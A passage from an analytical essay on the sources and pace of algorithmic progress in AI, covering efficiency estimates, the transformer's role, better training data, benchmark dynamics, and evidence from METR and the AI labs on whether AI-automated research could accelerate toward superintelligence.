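By a rough estimate from these numbers, better methods supplied slightly more than half of recent progress. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods account for about 0.30 of that. Fourfold growth in computation would add 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23, which is nearly all the rest. But the value of *k* comes from only 12 models. The computation needed to reach a given capability falls fourfold a year if *k* is estimated from the Llama 2 family alone, and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama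 3.1. The full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

### Six times a year or sixty

A much higher estimate appeared the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Its author, Aaron Scher, is on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He took scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and looked for the model that reached each level with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

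Scher calls this catch-up, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier, where developers build models more capable than any before. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that a capability is possible and can learn from the model that already has it. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much computation to train, not counting the computation used to train the larger model.

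Part of the gap between sixfold and sixtyfold comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models where they could identify them. Scher included them because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Some of the recent models he included also do much more computation when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training.

Unusual models also affect Scher's method. It follows the model that used the least computation to reach each level of capability, so one estimate that is far too low can set the trend. A wasteful model that reaches a level first can also distort the trend. At one level, the computation needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 had reached that level first, using an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, though Scher admits that AI methods had not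 improved tenfold in that week.

A commenter suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and a very large Llama model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. His overall guess for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

| Estimate | Annual fall in computation | Main weakness |
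|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | assumes all laboratories have equally good methods |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | depends on three families of models |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× or 57× | sensitive to unusual models |

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method as Scher. They found a median of about tenfold, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and considered the method unreliable. Scher replies that the method Ho and colleagues prefer relies on even fewer models. Both criticisms seem fair.

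DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. Scher also forecast that a model trained with a twentieth of the computation would reach 65 by 29 September 2026. That date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has changed its index so much that the best model in September 2026 scored only 58. Checking the forecast would require running the old tests again.

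The frontier rate is more relevant to forecasting ASI than the catch-up rate, because the first developers of ASI will have no ASI to copy. The catch-up rate matters more for how quickly others could follow.

### Taking the transformer apart

None of these estimates identifies the specific improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models and removed or replaced one component at a time (ablation) to see how much each had contributed. The components included the method for tracking word order and the procedure for adjusting the model during training.

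Most changes gained less than a factor of two. The oldest design the researchers tested was an LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. Moving from the LSTM to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements gained a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Including estimates from other studies for better text and other changes brought the total to only about 76, far below 22,000.

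Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. In their measurements, the avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is the amount of computation. Halving the avoidable loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much computation for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18.

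In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gap grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. They estimate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of models in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and many times larger by 2023.

A second change, in how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training text, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into bigger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase both by the same factor. Kaplan's team got this wrong partly because its experiments were small.

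This is how the gains add up at the scale of 2023:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

Watt's condenser probably accounted for a quarter to a third of the steam engine's measured gains. By a similar count, the transformer accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gains in AI. Its advantage over the LSTM kept widening after 2017 as developers bought more computers, so part of its share required no further ideas. Someone tracking the total gains each year could have mistaken that growth for new inventions.

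The apparent pace of progress also depends on what new models are compared with. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs as computation grows, but that their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which means no annual progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that put this advantage at 7-fold or 20-fold, and rising with scale, so the twofold figure may be too low.

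Forethought's estimates suggest that efficiency would have improved more slowly if computation had stopped growing. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the scale developers actually reached, but 155-fold at a fixed, much smaller scale. The time for efficiency to double was about 7 months in the first case and 13 in the second. Nearly all of the gain at the fixed scale came from the transformer. These estimates are higher than those in the table.

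The experiments were tiny, though. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the researchers had to extrapolate over a more than 100,000-fold increase in computation to reach the models of 2023. If their measured difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter in either direction, one version of the calculation gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The experiments may also have made LSTMs look worse than they are, because few people have worked out how to train large ones well. The two main changes still account for most of the gain in all these checks, so the conclusion that a few changes dominated is more certain than any of the totals.

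If it is right, a useful idea can look unimpressive until somebody tries it on a large enough model, and researchers may already have discarded such ideas. But Forethought points out that more computation also makes useful ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly made version might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and people would have noticed.

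### Better text

Some researchers think much of the progress came from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with. In *The least understood driver*, Ho compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for the alternative explanation, that developers have learned to select, clean and generate much better text.

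In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the gains from newer training text with the gains from newer recipes for building models. They chose a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both at once gained about 57% a year, or roughly 15-fold in six years, which is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate gains.

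This doesn't contradict the ablations, because Patel and Han started in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Together, the studies suggest that one design change brought a large gain that grew with scale, and that most later gains at small scale came from better text. Improving text is usually slow work with many small decisions, so it looks far more like the work of the Cornish engineers than like Watt's invention of the condenser.

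Better text may matter less in the largest models, however, because they can learn from a much messier collection than small models, which have little capacity and need carefully chosen text. The experiments also don't capture the full value of some new designs, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because they count only the computation saved on a small model. Training on thousands of chips for months can fail in many ways, and several changes to the transformer were useful mainly because they made such long runs possible.

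Ho considers both explanations important but doubts that they fully account for the rapid progress people have measured. He notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and that better data explains this more easily than a few designs that improve with scale.

### A jump or a bend?

The transformer, the most important change of design in modern AI, would probably have missed AI Impacts' list of technological jumps, which counted only those worth ten or more years of progress. At the scale of 2017, it was a roughly 77-fold improvement. If methods were improving 2.8-fold a year, as Ho's 2024 study implies, that is about four years of progress at once. But that average includes the transformer's own contribution. A fairer comparison uses the slower pace of all other improvements, which makes the step worth seven or eight years.

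The effect of training on human feedback, which arrived with ChatGPT in late 2022, is harder to find in the record. This training can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting text, so estimates based on loss leave it out. Epoch AI cites earlier work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that a single improvement made after the main training typically gave a gain of 5 to 30 times. But when Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace on their capability scale, they found one well after ChatGPT. Their method fits only one change, so it could have missed a smaller one.

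That break came in April 2024, when the leading models' yearly gain nearly doubled, from 0.35 units to 0.69. The likely cause is training for reasoning, which reached the public that September with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. At sixfold progress a year, that equals about fifteen months of progress.

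Progress remained faster after that gain, whereas a one-time gain would have lifted the scores once and then let them return to their old pace. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the measure as its Capabilities Index. The leading score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. Reasoning therefore seems to have raised the rate of progress, perhaps because it gave developers a new kind of training to expand.

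The evidence for the bend is decent but not conclusive. Its estimated date is five months before o1, though a line fitted to so few leading models could easily be off by that much. In simulations where progress never sped up, the same method indicated an acceleration 38% of the time. But METR found a similar change using different data. The length of task that AI systems could complete had been doubling every seven months, and from 2024 it seemed to double every four months.

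A capable language model was a prerequisite for both human feedback and reasoning, in the sense used for the steam engine. Ho suggests that the basic ideas existed or could have existed earlier, but that both would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) explains why for reasoning. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and training on large amounts of text had finally made models good enough to do so.

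### One test and many tests

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose far more suddenly than Epoch's index. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions on 3 September. At its usual pace, Epoch's index would have risen by about seven points in the same period.

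The formula behind the index shows how both could happen. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the difficulty of the test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, is high when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can then answer most of the others.

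If α(*C* − *D*) starts at −5 and rises by 1 every month, the monthly scores are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The score rises by 4 points over the first two months and by 46 points over the last two, even though capability improves at the same speed throughout.

ARC-AGI-3 followed this pattern quite closely. Between the two scores above, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July. The formula converts the three scores to −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of about 1.1 a month until July and 1.0 a month afterwards. The underlying pace hardly changed, although the raw score seemed to accelerate sharply, rising about 30 points in four months and then another 32 in six weeks.

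The curve probably explains only part of the rise. For general progress at the pace of the index to produce all of it, the slope, α, would have to be about 19. Ho and colleagues set the scale so that α is 1 for WinoGrande, an older language test. A slope of 19 seems unlikely, so the skills that ARC-AGI-3 requires may have improved faster than most others, perhaps because developers worked on them once the test was public. The software around the model also matters. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

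Ho and colleagues warned that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests, because nearly every model is still on the flat part of the curve. One of the hardest tests on their list in late 2025 was the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026.

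So a sudden rise on one test is poor evidence of a new insight. A score near zero is also poor evidence that AI lacks an essential idea, because models may instead be a few months from rapid improvement on that test.

### A forecast about mathematics

In 2025, Tsvi forecast that language models would probably not come up with interesting mathematical concepts, or do insightful science by themselves, within the next few years. Tests with known answers are also a poor way to check this forecast, because a model could answer very hard questions by combining ideas it had read about and still be unable to form such concepts itself.

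Demski's experience at the time gave the forecast some support. He found language models helpful for discussing textbook category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, the models usually produced a plausible argument with a simple logical error, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made similar errors that were harder to spot.

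On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

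Lean is good at catching the kind of errors that Demski found. A proof that assumes its own conclusion will fail the check, however convincing it looks, and anyone with the files can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new. Human experts need to read the other manuscripts, which OpenAI warns could contain errors. The day after the release, mathematicians had barely had time to start checking.

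If even a modest share of the results hold up, language models have moved well beyond the failures Demski described, and anyone who expected them to remain unable to prove new theorems was wrong. A correct proof of an existing conjecture doesn't refute Tsvi's narrower forecast, because people had already supplied the concepts and decided that the question was interesting. A proof can contain a valuable new concept, but a computer can't check for that. Better evidence would be mathematicians using a definition from one of these manuscripts in their own work, which could take years to become clear.

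## Whether AI researchers could shorten the wait

Newcomen's engines advanced steam power a little by draining the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to invent improvements such as the separate condenser. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, and they may eventually do most of the research too. This is the biggest difference between the two gaps. It takes about twenty years to raise another inventor, whereas a company with a spare computer can start another copy of an AI that does research almost immediately.

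### When progress feeds on itself

In the idea production function, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ, technology (*A*) advances faster when more researchers (*L*) work on it. Since φ seems to be below 1, the growth rate falls if the number of researchers stays the same. Now suppose AI systems do the research, and let *A* measure how efficiently their programs use computers. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes

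dA/dt = *k* A^(λ + φ)

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *k* A^(λ + φ − 1). If λ + φ is above 1, this rate rises as *A* rises, and growth outruns an exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes a year.

| λ + φ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
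| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the programs about a thousand times as efficient. In the last row, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Real programs would reach some limit first, though it may be distant. By one measure that Forethought cites, language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

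Kremer's model of population has the same structure, in which more people find more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed this loop with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* in April 2025, when they published the *AI 2027* scenario with several colleagues. Alexander argued that the loop stopped working around 1960, when birth rates began to fall, and that AI researchers would start it again.

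It is uncertain whether λ + φ is above 1 for AI research. Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that he and his colleagues had estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software, including computer vision and language models, and that the results were consistent with either acceleration or plain exponential growth. Forethought is slightly more optimistic and estimates a roughly even chance that AI research would keep accelerating by itself.

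### A fixed supply of computers

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and nearly all the rest on experiments and unreleased models. New data centres take a long time to build, so if AI research sped up suddenly, the supply of computing power for experiments would be almost fixed.

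Adding this supply, *E*, to the formula gives

dA/dt = δ (L^*a* E^(1 − *a*))^λ A^φ

where *a* is the weight of researchers relative to experiments. With *E* fixed and *L* growing in proportion to *A*, the exponent on *A* falls from λ + φ to *a*λ + φ. Suppose λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, which add up to 1.2. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, *a* is a half and the exponent drops to 0.8. The ten doublings then take 20 years instead of 5.8, and each one is slower than the last.

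In this version, extra thinking can still partly make up for missing experiments. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing, additional researchers would not help once the computers were fully used. The exponent would then be just φ, or 0.4, and ten doublings would take more than 120 years.

Patel reasonably objected that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many experiments, the exponent returns to 1.2. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. The transformer's advantage, for example, was modest in small models and enormous in large ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones, they will use much of the saved computing power on bigger experiments.

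Kokotajlo asked some AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. As Patel recounts it, they thought they would make about a third of their usual progress, which implies that progress rises with roughly the 0.32 power of computing power. With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.4, the exponent on *A* would then be 0.88, so a fixed supply of computing power would still stop the acceleration, but only just.

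Ege Erdil doubts that such answers tell us much, because a researcher who imagines losing most of their computers still expects to learn from the discoveries of people who kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has thirty times less computing power. Besiroglu thinks experiments matter a lot. He points out that algorithms have tended to improve about as fast as hardware, that most advances come from laboratories with many chips, and that several of the biggest, including the transformer, were ways of using more computing power.

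Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer computers. But Erdil had claimed only that a shortage of either researchers or computing power can hold research back, which doesn't mean the laboratory with the most computers always wins. He compared research to an army, which can lose because of bad generals but can't win with only a hundred soldiers, even if its generals are brilliant. An attempt to measure how well researchers can replace computing power was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. This experiment would be expensive but would provide much better evidence than a survey.

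### Geniuses among hunter-gatherers

The distinction between thinking and testing also matters for the original analogy. Suppose a hundred people as gifted as Newton or Watt had been born into a band of foragers 12,000 years ago, knew only what other foragers knew, and all wanted a steam engine. How long would they take to build one?

Thought alone could get them far. Anyone who drinks through a hollow reed is using atmospheric pressure, and a clever enough person might work out why the water rises. The group could invent writing and arithmetic, teach their children what they learned, and perhaps sketch something like Newcomen's cycle within a generation.

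Geniuses could not find out just by thinking which rocks contain copper, how hot a furnace has to be, or which mixture of metals makes a sound casting. They would need to run many experiments. They would choose them well and learn more from each failure, but they would still fail sometimes. Newcomen discovered the air trapped in his cylinder only by running the engine, and Watt took eleven years to build a full-scale version of his idea, even in a country with many foundries.

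The geniuses would also need many more people. Making a cylinder nearly two feet across requires miners, charcoal burners and metalworkers, and others to grow their food. If this takes a town of 10,000, and the population grows by 3% a year, which is very fast, a hundred people would need about 155 years to reach that size. They could save time by recruiting their neighbours, or settle for a small bronze model that did no useful work.

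So a century or two seems a reasonable guess, compared with the 11,700 years that passed between the first farms and Newcomen's steam engine. The guess depends heavily on the size of the town, but it suggests that genius could have shortened the wait by a factor of perhaps 75, and that more genius would have made little difference after the first generation or so.

AI researchers would be in a much better position than these foragers. The chips, power stations and factories already exist, and copying a program is far quicker than raising a child. But they would still need to run experiments, and much would depend on how many they could run on the available computers and how much they learned from each.

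### Rome, Australia and the savannah

Patel suggested a similar case, in which the emperor Constantine decides that Rome should have an industrial revolution and learns that he needs machines, but has no idea what to do next. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and imagined sending back modern people to help, who would know roughly where technology was heading but not how to build most of it. The industrial revolution came well over a thousand years after Constantine, and Kokotajlo wondered whether they could bring it about in 200 years, or even 20.

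Patel would rather send people who know how history turned out than a superintelligence that doesn't. Kokotajlo would choose the superintelligence, because it could work out the general direction for itself and would need less practice to learn each skill. AI researchers can't get advice from anyone who has already built ASI, so only Kokotajlo's choice resembles their situation. People who expect a short wait therefore have to rely on greater intelligence, the less certain of the two advantages.

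They also disagreed about how inventors work. Patel thought that Newcomen and Watt were just messing around, and that nobody planned the steam engine as a route to the industrial revolution. Alexander replied that even lucky discoveries usually come to very clever people who have spent years on something related. The engine's history partly supports both views, because neither inventor was planning a new economy but both worked for years on a definite problem.

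Patel then brought up Henrich's work on cumulative culture. Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people ate well, which suggests that intelligence is of little use without inherited knowledge. Alexander thought the comparison was unfair, because Aboriginal Australians had a head start of 50,000 years. He said a team of modern ethnobotanists would need far less time than that to find out which Australian plants are safe to eat.

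He is surely right about the ethnobotanists, but they would arrive with chemistry, microscopes and a method for running trials, all inherited from earlier generations. They are no more intelligent than the people who first settled Australia, so their speed is better evidence for the value of accumulated knowledge than for the value of intelligence. This still supports the case for fast AI research, since AI systems start with almost everything people have written down.

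Patel also worried that a million AI researchers might need a long time to learn to organise themselves. Humans on the savannah 200,000 years ago were already clever, but they couldn't simply have thought up the joint-stock company, and people took a very long time to learn to cooperate in large numbers. Alexander expects the AI researchers to find this easier, because developers can train them to share a goal, as the members of an ant colony do. Kokotajlo added that they could borrow human institutions, and that at 50 times human speed, they would gain 250 years of experience in five years.

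That last figure is too high if much of the work is waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times faster must still wait a month for a month-long training run. *AI 2027* accounts for some of this. Kokotajlo says its forecast assumes strongly diminishing returns to extra copies, so that by the time AI does all the research, the main limits are computing power and "research taste", the ability to choose experiments well. Even so, in the scenario, fully automated research improves algorithms about 25 times as fast as people do now. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario.

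### The horsepower objection

Besiroglu thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" is misleading. He told Patel that it is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines gave people far more power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of these changes. He expects AI to transform the economy just as broadly, with intelligence as one contribution among many.

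In a discussion for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply this to research. Erdil says science depends on mathematics but also on perhaps hundreds of other things, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't produce a flood of new technology. Barnett thinks most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work, like moving goods and maintaining equipment, and much less from what Dario Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a data center".

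The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages. They expect the later stages to take decades, as they did with electricity, however quickly the methods improve.

These are strong arguments about the economy but weaker ones about when ASI will arrive. A laboratory doesn't have to reform the law or rebuild cities to train a better model. Most of what it needs is already in its data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu's point about experiments is a stronger objection because it applies inside the laboratory too.

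Patel suggested another way the outside world could slow AI down. AI systems may be able to reach human ability only by learning from real work, and they would then have to wait for that work to happen. Kokotajlo answered that for AI research, the real work takes place on the company's own computers. That is a good answer for writing and testing programs, but it is less convincing for ASI, which has to outperform people at almost everything, including many tasks whose results can't be checked quickly.

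Besiroglu also conceded that if AGI did arrive by 2027, better software alone would quite likely then cause very rapid progress. There would have been too little time to build many more computers, so AGI that early would mean that better software could produce most of the progress. Someone who expects a long wait for AGI can therefore still expect very rapid progress if it arrives early.

### A century in a decade

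Forethought argues that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even allowing for these obstacles. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Forethought estimates that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because available computing power grows 2.5-fold and the computation each system needs falls to a tenth. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to 25-fold a year.

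Forethought then uses an idea production function with diminishing returns to estimate that a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or to nearly double every year. Its conservative scenario assumes that companies can no longer train larger models and that AI research doesn't accelerate by itself. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which leaves a very large margin for error.

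Forethought uses some of that margin for experiments and equipment, raising the required growth to 10,000-fold. It gives several reasons why these needs won't slow progress too much. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Average progress across fields could also reach a century's worth even if medicine stood still, provided mathematics and computer science advanced very quickly.

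The margin may be smaller than it looks, because a millionfold increase in thinking helps much less if experiments are the limit. In the earlier formula with a fixed amount of testing per idea, it doesn't help at all. The argument about averages also applies better to technology as a whole than to a single invention. Newcomen couldn't have made up for a missing cylinder with an excellent boiler. If ASI needs one thing that AI researchers are slow to find, rapid progress in everything else won't bring ASI sooner.

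The claim is also about what happens after AI matches human researchers, a point Forethought thinks AI is likely to reach within two decades, so it doesn't justify a shorter estimate of the wait until then. But less capable AI systems can still help with research, and there is now some evidence of how much.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is competing with it for investors and staff. Both have reasons to make their progress sound impressive. Anthropic also has a reason to play its progress down, because faster research would commit it to stricter security.

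Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because a long program isn't necessarily useful. Anthropic adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

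The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to study. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

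Anthropic has also set itself a threshold. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The company plans to make its models harder to steal and its AI development easier to monitor before it reaches the threshold. In August it reported that it was still below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that it had already passed the threshold.

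### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine the question, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and gives a higher figure than the company's own August finding.

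METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is much less sure of that number.

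The measurement is fragile. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The result also relies on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone who looks only at released models could reasonably see one jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

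METR raises further doubts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the work.

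Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who defended the cuts on the grounds that explaining what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He may well be right, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR is still a better source than the company's own announcements, since it drew its own conclusions and was free to say how much was missing.

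Anthropic's employees report much larger gains from AI than the company appears to achieve. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original, so AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.7.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. If the polls are right, though, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.7-fold gain for the company would mean that AI speeds up about 44% of the work, while the other 56% takes as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the total speed-up would stay below 1.8-fold. To go much faster, the company would have to speed up the rest, which could be waiting for experiments, making decisions or coming up with ideas.

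### Can the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of pace doesn't show that AI research can now accelerate by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it can do so only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the effect of having more capable AI to help. This condition is a more general version of λ + φ > 1. Two of them, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, so their paper and METR's assessment are not fully independent.

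They estimate the condition in steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year, so in the long run, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must at least double research productivity. This works out at roughly 15% for each point.
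4. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the true figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

So by their estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. All the inputs are rough, and the 9% depends on the same kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

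A loop that can't sustain itself can still make a large difference. At a return of 9%, one doubling of efficiency from outside, for example from hiring more people, leads to nearly 0.6 of a further doubling through better AI, then about a third of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 doublings. A laboratory could therefore more than double its pace while well short of self-sustaining acceleration, which is compatible with what METR found. If the return rose to 12%, still below the threshold, the total would be about 4.5 doublings. Shortly before the threshold, then, a modest improvement in AI's usefulness could speed up progress dramatically.

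But below the threshold, progress would eventually slow again if companies stopped adding people and computers, even with AI doing much of the research.

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

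AI will probably help most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making programs run faster. AI researchers could shorten the wait a great deal if ASI needs only more of that kind of work, but they might not if it also needs a new idea of the sort Tsvi describes. Suppose ASI requires ten years of ordinary improvements, followed by an average wait of ten years for one insight. AI that makes the improvements ten times as fast but doesn't help with the insight would cut the average total from 20 years to 11. AI that makes them a thousand times as fast would save only about one more year.

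McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), supports this. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study had only these two cases, and its main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's best model. Repeating it with newer models would show whether their judgement is improving as quickly as their programming.
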